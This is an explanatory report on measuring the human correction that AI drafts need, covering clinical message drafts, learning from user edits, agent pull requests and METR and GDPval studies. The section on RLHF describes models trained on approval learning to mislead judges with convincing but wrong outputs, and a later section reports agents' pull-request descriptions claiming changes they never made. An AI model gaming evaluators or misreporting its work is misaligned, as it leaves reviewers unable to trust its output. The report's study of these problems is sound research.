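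Measuring speed in words, as translation studies do, would make the drafts look much more helpful. The medians work out to about 13 words a minute from a blank page and 21 with a useful draft, a gain of over 60%. But while the source text roughly determines the length of a translation, a reply has no fixed length, so a draft can raise the word count without saving the clinician time or telling the patient anything more useful.

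The largest of these field studies found a small saving. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the median response time as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But this comparison covers only the replies that staff sent, so it leaves out any time they spent reading drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

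Research from 2026 supports this. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study that found no drop in clinicians' after-hours work. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) describes work by Poursoltan and colleagues on which edits took doctors the most time. Messages about clinical interpretation took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took more time in total. A developer would start with scheduling to save time, but probably with clinical interpretation to reduce harm.

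Better drafts may still reduce the work of editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated competing drafts for 51 messages. They expected to edit the drafts from two hospital-managed systems less than those from the records company Epic, but nobody timed the editing. The systems differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness, so the lower expected effort may have had little to do with accuracy.

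### Learning from what users change

Hospitals already hold the records that a system would need to learn from these edits and write drafts that need less editing. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) assembled 146,681 such records, each with a patient message, draft and final reply, from about three months at Stanford Health Care to classify the drafts' errors.

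Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out a framework for this called PRELUDE. In each round, the user supplies a document or notes, an agent writes a draft and the user edits it. The cost of the round is the edit distance between the two versions, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agent's goal is to make the total as small as possible:

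*Total cost = sum of the edit distances between each draft and the user's version*

PRELUDE assumes that an unstated preference, such as "bullet points, brief", explains all the user's edits. CIPHER, Gao and colleagues' method for finding that preference, keeps a list of past tasks, each with a written description of the preference that seemed to apply. It doesn't retrain the language model. For a new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past tasks, combines them and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the user then edits the draft substantially, CIPHER prompts the model to infer what preference would explain the changes and stores the answer. If the user changes little or nothing, it stores the description it just used.

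Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences varied with the kind of document. The table gives the total edit cost for the best version of each method.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Showing the model similar past edits | 38,560 | 30,949 |
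| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Telling the model the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. In a small test with three people, 60% of its summaries needed no edits, compared with 77% when the model was given the true preference. The participants edited to match a preference the researchers gave them, not their own.

The simulated user edited a draft only if it didn't satisfy the hidden preference, so a summary in the right style could contain a false statement and still go unedited. The experiment shows that a system can learn someone's preferences from their edits, but not that its drafts become more accurate.

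### Three ways to lower the cost

The effort accounting from the beginning of the report shows why this matters. If each repair or optional change takes one edit, then:

*Edit cost = errors in the draft × (1 − missed error rate) + unnecessary edits*

A system can reduce the amount of editing by making fewer errors, by matching the user's taste so that fewer optional changes seem worthwhile, or by making errors that the user is less likely to notice. In this invented example, each approach reduces the amount of editing from ten to seven, assuming that every repair succeeds and no edit introduces an error.

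| | Original system | Fewer errors | Better match to taste | Less noticeable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors repaired | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Unnecessary edits | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Edit cost** | **10** | **7** | **7** | **7** |
| **Errors in the final version** | **4** | **2** | **4** | **7** |

A training method that receives only the edit cost would reward all three equally, although one halves the errors that reach the reader and another nearly doubles them. If some drafts contain errors that users overlook, those drafts score better, and training makes similar drafts more likely, even if nobody intends it.

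CIPHER can go wrong in this way only to a limited extent, because it learns only short descriptions of preferences. But it treats an unedited draft as a sign that its description of the user's preferences was right. If a doctor overlooked the mistaken stomach bug, CIPHER would keep the description behind that draft and reuse it for similar messages. A method that changed the model itself could learn much more from the same unedited draft.

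Edits can be a poor guide to quality even when they reflect a genuine preference. Some clinicians told Seegmiller and colleagues that contingency plans, such as what to do if dizziness starts, burden patients more than they help. A system that learned from those clinicians' edits would stop including such plans. The clinicians would then have less to edit, whether or not patients were better off.

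One alternative is to learn from replies that people wrote without a draft, which can't contain errors carried over from one. Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models on 144,000 past exchanges from a hospital network that was slow to adopt AI. After training, a larger share of the models' text matched the clinicians' replies, but the drafts covered less of what the clinicians had said, and still only 2% of them asked about symptoms. Adding training examples rewritten to improve particular elements, including questions, raised that to 29%. Even when a model learns from unaided replies, someone still has to decide what a good reply contains.

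### Does training on approval hide errors?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a closely related training signal, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. RLHF usually works by collecting people's judgments of the answers, training a second model to predict those judgments, and then training the first model to score well on the predictions.

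The study used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

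For the reading task, the researchers tried one signal based on judgments of similar arguments and another based on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a predictor, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training signal | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
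|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The share of wrong outputs that people approved, which is equivalent to the missed error rate, rose by 18 to 24 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise therefore can't be explained by a better system removing the obvious errors, which can increase the share of errors that translators miss.

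The judges didn't try less hard, either. They spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of those tests and were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test that the judge wrote. On the reading task, the trained model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions.

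Several differences limit how far these figures apply to edited drafts. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The judges had little time, and even before the training, those on the reading task had an error rate of 41–43%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also only had to say whether an output was correct. Someone who edits a reply and puts their name to it might read it more carefully, or might miss the error anyway, as most of the doctors in the simulation did. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that training on an imperfect human signal can make errors harder to notice, but they didn't train a model to reduce edit distance, so the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

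When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct, accuracy improved and people approved wrong outputs far less often. Programmers can get closer to rewarding correctness by writing more thorough tests. A hospital has no test suite for a reply to a worried parent, so it would have to pay clinicians to check a sample of the drafts their colleagues sent unchanged.

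## Agent-written pull requests: changes before and after merging

Software projects have tests and keep a history of every change. Researchers can compare an agent's first version with the version a project accepted, then check months later whether anyone had to fix the accepted code. Most of this research uses public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code.

### What a repository records

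A repository holds a project's files and their earlier versions. Programmers and agents save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with an author, a date and a short message. A pull request combines one or more commits with a description. Reviewers can comment on it or add their own commits, and then a maintainer, someone who runs the project, merges or closes it. After a merge, later commits may change the same lines, and a maintainer can revert the merge, which undoes the whole change.

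By analogy with translation, the agent's first commit is the draft, the merged code is the final version, and the commits in between are the correction. Suppose an agent submits this function for calculating an average price:

```python
def average_price(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order.price
    return total / len(orders)
```

The last line crashes the program if there are no orders, so a reviewer inserts two lines near the top that return zero in that case. The project's formatting tool then changes the indentation from four spaces to two. Version histories usually count a changed line as one deletion and one addition.

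| Commit | Lines added | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first version | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewer's fix for an empty list | 2 | 0 |
| New indentation | 6 | 6 |

*Revision size = (lines added + lines deleted after the first commit) ÷ lines changed in the first commit*

The revision comes to (2 + 12) ÷ 5, or 280% of the original. Comparing only the first and last versions, as HTER does, gives six additions and four deletions, or 200%. Ignoring spaces leaves only the reviewer's two lines, or 40%. That is the most useful figure here, but ignoring spaces isn't always safe, because indentation can change what a Python program does.

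Formatting changes inflate edit counts in real projects too. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked the lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. Of the later edits to the content of those lines, 18.8% changed only spaces. One commit restyled 128 lines written by Cognition's agent Devin. A simple count gives 128 modifications, but only 17 remain after excluding changes to names, values and formatting. The stricter count can miss real corrections, such as changing a wrong tax rate from 0.5 to 0.05, because it excludes changes to values.

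### What changes before a merge

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code between February and April 2025. They found these pull requests by searching for the label "Generated with Claude Code" in 157 projects. For comparison, they chose 567 pull requests without that label, by the same people in the same projects.

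| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged with a single commit | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Commits after the first, if any (median) | 2 | 2 |
| Lines changed after the first commit, relative to it (median) | 94.3% | 121.1% |

Maintainers merged significantly fewer of the agent's pull requests. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share merged with a single commit, or in the number of commits, files or lines in the revisions. This doesn't show that they needed equal correction, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in single-commit merges runs from about 10 percentage points lower for the agent to 3 points higher.

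Watanabe and colleagues treat a single commit as code accepted without changes, and any later commits as revision. But a developer may correct the agent's code before the first commit, and an agent may make several commits before anyone looks at its work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports a median of one commit for merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and four for those from GitHub's Copilot. Counting every commit after the first as revision would therefore make Copilot's work look more heavily corrected, even if some of the extra commits were just the agent saving its progress.

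Watanabe and colleagues also read the later commits in the 214 merged agent pull requests that had them. One pull request could have several kinds of revision.

| Revisions included | Share of revised agent pull requests |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Restructuring without changing behaviour | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
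| Tests | 16.4% |
| New features | 15.4% |
| Build settings | 14.0% |

Bug fixes appeared in 102 pull requests, about a fifth of the agent's merged work. In one, the agent's program gave a warning and continued when it failed to read or write a file, and the revision made it stop. Other revisions weren't corrections in the same sense, such as one that added multi-line comments to a tool the agent had built with only basic commenting.

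The categories are approximate because the two people who assigned them initially agreed on only 64% of the labels. They didn't classify revisions to the human pull requests, so we can't tell whether human code needed fewer bug fixes.

### When the agent makes the corrections

If a programmer writes "use the payment code we already have", the agent may rewrite 500 lines across a dozen files. Another programmer may spend an hour tracing a rounding error and then change a single line. Measured by edit distance, the first pull request looks hundreds of times worse, even though the second took more human effort to correct.

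Developers often leave corrections to the agent. In the revised pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied, 41.1% had at least one later commit that listed Claude as a co-author, as did 34.1% of all the later commits. Developers can leave out the co-author label, so the true shares may be higher. Codex doesn't sign its commits, which appear under the developer's name, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to exclude Codex when they measured how much of the code agents had written.

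Review comments can show some of the human effort that edit counts miss. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's comments into instructions to agents, commands to other automated tools, and everything else. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, instructions to agents made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of those on people's. But a reviewer may read for a long time before writing a short instruction. Another measure is how many times a reviewer returns to the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

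### Merges with little recorded review

The lack of changes to a pull request doesn't show whether anyone checked it. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Another 23% had been reviewed only by other agents, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures don't prove that nobody read the code, because a maintainer can read it carefully and merge it without commenting. A recorded comment doesn't prove careful reading either, because the "human review" category includes remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me). The low level of human participation also doesn't seem specific to agents' work. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed or discussed 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans', counting those with no recorded review as having no participation.

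Who reviews the code also matters. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that when people review an agent's pull request, the only reviewer is most often the person who gave the agent the task. That person is an independent reviewer if we think of the agent as the author, but is checking their own work if we think of it as a tool. They may know exactly what the code should do, but they may also have misunderstood the problem when they wrote the instructions.

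An edit measure is safest when it separates pull requests that someone demonstrably reviewed from those with no recorded review. Otherwise, a team could lower its average revision size just by merging more code unread.

### Rejected work and misleading descriptions

Rejected work has no corrected version to compare with the draft. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something, in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* Maintainers had merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and the rest were still open. In one closed request, an agent tried to fix a mismatch between versions of Microsoft software modules. It added several commits in response to reviewers, but the tests kept failing and a maintainer gave up on the request. The repository contains the agent's revisions but no acceptable version, so there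 is no way to calculate how much correction the code still needed.

Leaving out unmerged pull requests can distort a comparison between agents. Maintainers merged 81.6% of Codex's fixes but only 42.9% of Devin's. A study of edits to merged code would therefore exclude far more of Devin's attempts than Codex's, and might miss most of Devin's worst work.

Counting every rejection as a failure would also be misleading. Alam and colleagues read 326 of the closed pull requests and identified a main reason for each. These were the most common:

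| Reason for closing | Share |
|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 22.1% |
| Failed tests | 18.1% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 15.3% |
| Inactivity | 9.2% |
| Low priority or no longer relevant | 8.0% |

Technical problems and failures to build or deploy the software together account for about 39% of the cases. In many others, the code may have been good. In another 4.9%, maintainers rejected the pull request after the agent had responded to their feedback, so people had spent time reviewing successive versions that the project never used.

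Reviewers can also waste effort when an agent misdescribes its work. Suppose a description claims that the agent added tests for an empty list, but there are none. The reviewer has to search for them to find out whether they are missing or in another file. If the reviewer then writes the tests, the diff (the lines that differ between two versions) shows the new tests but not the search.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used an automatic score to look for mismatches between the description and the code in 23,247 agent pull requests. They flagged 406 (1.7%) as seriously inconsistent. Annotators classified the problems in 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, and in 45.4% the main problem was a claim about changes that the agent hadn't made.

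Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The flagged ones they merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues call the difference about 40 wasted hours per pull request, but these are elapsed hours, including nights and waiting, rather than working hours. The flagged pull requests had fewer comments on average. More than half came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Some were probably placeholders for unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

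Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared the wording and meaning of descriptions with the code in 24,014 merged agent pull requests, and found that agents' descriptions matched the code at least as closely as people's did. The two results are compatible because Ogenrwot and Businge studied only merged work, and maintainers seldom merge pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatch the code. Average similarity can also be high when a few descriptions contain false claims, since a description can use all the right terms and still be wrong about whether the agent ran a test.

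### Fixes after the merge

After a translation job ends, researchers usually have to hire someone to find the errors that the editor missed, but users and programmers keep finding some of the errors left in merged code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used later fixes to study 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents and 5,044 from people. The agents' work dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

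For each merged pull request, the researchers counted another in the same repository as a possible fix if it merged within 30 days, carried a "fix" label and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change routinely. Sharing a file doesn't prove that the later change repaired the earlier one, so they used a language model, which they had tested against human judgments, to read each pair and verify the fix. Among agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a verified one.

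Over the period when both groups could be compared, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix (pull requests with one divided by those without) were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes are rare, an agent's merged pull request was roughly 60% more likely to have one. A manual check suggested that about 90% of the verified fixes in each group were genuine, so false matches probably don't explain the gap.

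To interpret the gap as a difference in missed errors, we have to make some further assumptions:

*Verified fixes = missed errors × share that someone later fixes × share of those fixes that the search finds*

If people fix agents' errors sooner, more of those fixes will fall within the 30 days. If starting an agent is easy, a developer may open a separate pull request for a small fault they would otherwise fix as part of other work. Either effect could raise the agents' figure even if the code were no different. The search also misses slower fixes and those made in other files.

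When an agent's work needed fixing, the same agent submitted 69.6% of the verified fixes, people submitted 27.4%, and other agents submitted 3.0%. People submitted 89.1% of the fixes to human work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents "largely finish their own job", but their data identify who submitted each fix, not who found the error. A user may have reported a crash, and a developer may have spent an hour reproducing it before asking the agent for a fix.

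Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modified agents' code. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 69.6%, because they followed the code for at least five months and counted every modification, including new features, while the 69.6% covers only verified fixes within 30 days. Even within 30 days, agents opened only a quarter of all the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code, and about an eighth of those that changed code by agents that developers supervise more closely.

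Some early changes continue the original work rather than correct it. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin had modified its own merged code and found that 14 were of this kind. Some of the 14 continued the same feature or fix, while others were the next in a series of similar pull requests. Counting these commits as repairs would penalise an agent for delivering a large job in small pieces.

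### Few warnings at merge time

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also checked whether the record at merge time could have predicted which agent pull requests would need a fix. The pull requests that later needed one looked very similar to those that didn't. They had slightly shorter reviews, with fewer comments and less other activity, but hardly differed in the number of commits or the amount of revision.

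The pattern was clearer among pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files. One with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix, and one with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds. Heavy revision before a merge may therefore mean that errors remain, even though the revision presumably removed some. The simplest explanation is that difficult tasks need more work both before and after merging. A project could give pull requests with unusually many commits another review, but this would miss many of those that needed fixes.

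### How far to trust tests, bug reports and reversions

A failed test is good evidence of a problem if the test is correct and up to date. A pass is weaker evidence that the code works, especially if the agent wrote the test. One way to check a new test is to run it on the old code. For example, a test for an empty-list bug should fail before the fix and pass after it. If it passes both times, it isn't evidence that the fix worked.

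*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) applied this check to agents' attempts to make software faster. For most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Those tests may still show that the agent didn't break anything, but they provide no evidence that the program got faster, because slow code can also give correct answers. To show a speedup, someone has to time both versions on a realistic workload.

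Later bug reports can reveal errors that no test covered, but they depend on people using the code and reporting problems, so an error in a popular function may surface within hours while one in a rarely used setting may remain for years. Bug reports are also labeled unreliably; Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of five projects in which 33.8% were misclassified. Linking a bug to the change that caused it adds more uncertainty. A common method finds the last change to the lines that the fix altered, but the results differ for 6–13% of bug fixes if researchers use a different algorithm to compare the versions.

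How fixes are classified can even reverse a result. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 repositories and found that agents' code needed no more maintenance overall than people's, but had 1.49 times the rate of corrective changes. Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data and got a ratio of 1.37 when language models classified the changes, but 0.68 when simple keyword rules did. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The language models' classifications matched human labels much better than the keyword rules' did, so 1.37 is more credible, but it is too uncertain to show whether agents' code needs more correction.

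A reversion is easier to interpret, because someone decided the project was better off without the change. It doesn't prove the code was faulty, since a maintainer may remove a feature that arrived too early or conflicts with other work. Counting reversions also leaves out most small errors, because fixing them is easier than reverting the whole change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Maintainers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three agents didn't differ significantly from the human rate.

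The verified fixes put Codex and Devin in the opposite order.

| | Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Fix-related pull requests merged (Alam and colleagues) | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Merged pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Reversions within 90 days, relative to people (*Not All Agents Are Equal*) | about 0.5 times | about 1.3 times |

Codex looks better on merges and reversions, and Devin looks better on later fixes. The samples differ, and the agents worked in different projects, so the table can't show which one wrote better code. Teams that use Codex may prefer to repair a faulty change rather than revert it, or they may merge more code that needs a small repair later. Maintainers also rejected more of Devin's work, so any errors in it never reached the merged code. To find out how many errors reviewers miss, a project would also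 need to inspect a random sample of merged code that nobody has fixed, reverted or complained about.

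## Hours to usable work: code repair and professional deliverables

In several studies, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured or estimated the hours people spend making an agent's code acceptable, which a project's version history doesn't record. OpenAI has made a similar calculation for documents, slides and other professional work.

### A randomised trial with experienced developers

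In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each issue.

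The developers completed 246 issues averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished code to the project's usual review, made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported how long they worked before and after the review. Code in both conditions therefore had to pass the same review, whereas most of the translation experiments had no such check on the final version.

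Issues took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but developers had expected the issues in the AI group to take slightly longer anyway, and the 19% adjusts for that.

Lijo (2026) reanalyzes the same data in *Counting the Bandages* and points out that the 19% figure is for the typical issue, while the developers' total hours rose by about 24%. A more cautious method for such a small group of developers gives an interval for the 19% that just includes zero. Nobody did the same issue both with and without AI, so the data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

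Becker and colleagues analysed 84 hours of labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to its code. Counting edits to the accepted code would miss the time they spent reading suggestions they rejected.

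Reviewing and cleaning up can't explain the whole slowdown. If we subtract the 9% of time spent on this and change nothing else, the work still takes about 8% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.91 ≈ 1.08). Developers also had to write prompts, and they slowed down more on issues they already knew well, where they presumably needed the least help.

The result applies to tools from February to June 2025 and to people working on code they knew well. In a trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for a different kind of work. Their paper, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, describes giving 96 engineers the same assigned task and estimates that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error.

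### What people thought they had saved

Becker and colleagues also asked the developers, and outside experts, how much AI would change completion times.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers predicted fairly well how long an issue would take, with forecasts that correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions. But they misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because they never saw how long the same issue would have taken without it. Some translators in *DivEMT* made the opposite mistake and thought that drafts had slowed them down, so we can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

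People also tend to report only their own savings. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, asked respondents how much time their own tool had saved or lost them. In answer to another question, 55% of 299 respondents said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A colleague who sends an unchecked report may truthfully say that AI saved them an hour, even if someone else spends an hour correcting it.

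Estimating the from-scratch time afterwards can overstate the time AI saved. Epoch AI asked language models to judge how long merged pull requests from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

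### Why METR couldn't simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but by February 2026 it had decided that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). With AI allowed, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

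The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR thinks its lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) also put people off. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine issues that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submitted only the first nine, the trial would show no saving.

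Other problems affected the tasks developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. Some said the quality of their final code differed with and without AI. Developers who gave a task to an agent often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long the agent's task had taken.

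METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before and that its estimates are likely too low. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to fill in the missing tasks and people. It estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions its author chose to favour high values, so the figure shows how much selection might matter and isn't a best guess.

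METR has since turned partly to surveys, which it considers a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. Its May 2026 survey has separate questions about speed and about the value of what people produce. The two can differ if AI leads people to take on different tasks.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

The trial timed people who used AI as they worked. For an agent that works alone, the equivalent measure is the time someone needs to make its finished code usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) studied this with 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The issues had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without help, and METR ran its code against tests from the original developers that the agent hadn't seen.

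The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, each for a different issue, and found that none was ready to merge. They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
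| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One issue was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. It described only how the function should behave, but new code in the project should also come with tests and documentation. Each omission may be easy to fix, but every pull request had at least three of the five problems.

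The staff estimated how long a person would take to make each pull request mergeable. The average was 42 minutes across all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. In a test score, the four count as successes and the 11 as failures, but their average estimated repair times differ by only about 22 minutes.

On average, repair would take just over half of the 78 minutes that the maintainers had needed to do the work from scratch. A maintainer who needed more than the remaining 36 minutes to read the agent's code and find its problems would have finished sooner without the draft. METR calls its estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the original developer's solution, which a maintainer facing a new issue wouldn't have, and nobody timed an actual repair.

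### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study, METR (2026) used reviewers who maintain the software instead of its own staff. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest released in September 2025. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks scored automatically by running tests. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written the code. They decided whether to accept it, gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

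The maintainers also judged 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. So a refusal doesn't always mean the code is bad, just as translators edit parts of even a good human translation. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's code, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After the adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. The adjustment is sensible but imperfect because it assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent when judging human and AI code. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human solutions, which their projects had already merged.

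The reasons for rejection show progress that an acceptance rate can hide. Acceptance barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the solutions that maintainers rejected passed the tests and failed only on code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project's. Those solutions probably needed much less repair than ones that failed the tests.

This study was also more lenient than the earlier one. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally respond to a review and try again. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities, and suggests that a future study time how long agents and people take to reach a finished solution.

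### GDPval's time model

Documents, slides and financial analyses rarely have tests, so people have to judge them. OpenAI's GDPval contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

They then estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's output, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task from scratch. Every attempt costs the model's working time plus the review. Only rejected drafts add the time to do the task by hand, which gives:

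*Expected time = model time + review time + (chance of rejection × time to do it yourself)*

For GPT-5, the model time was about 4.5 minutes and the review time 109 minutes. Doing the task by hand took 404 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, so the calculation assumes that professionals reject the other 61%:

*4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes*

The professional takes 360 minutes instead of 404, which is about 1.12 times as fast. Comparing only the working times would make GPT-5 look 90 times as fast as the expert.

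| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed, model time only | Speed, one try and then redo | Speed, trying until one is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

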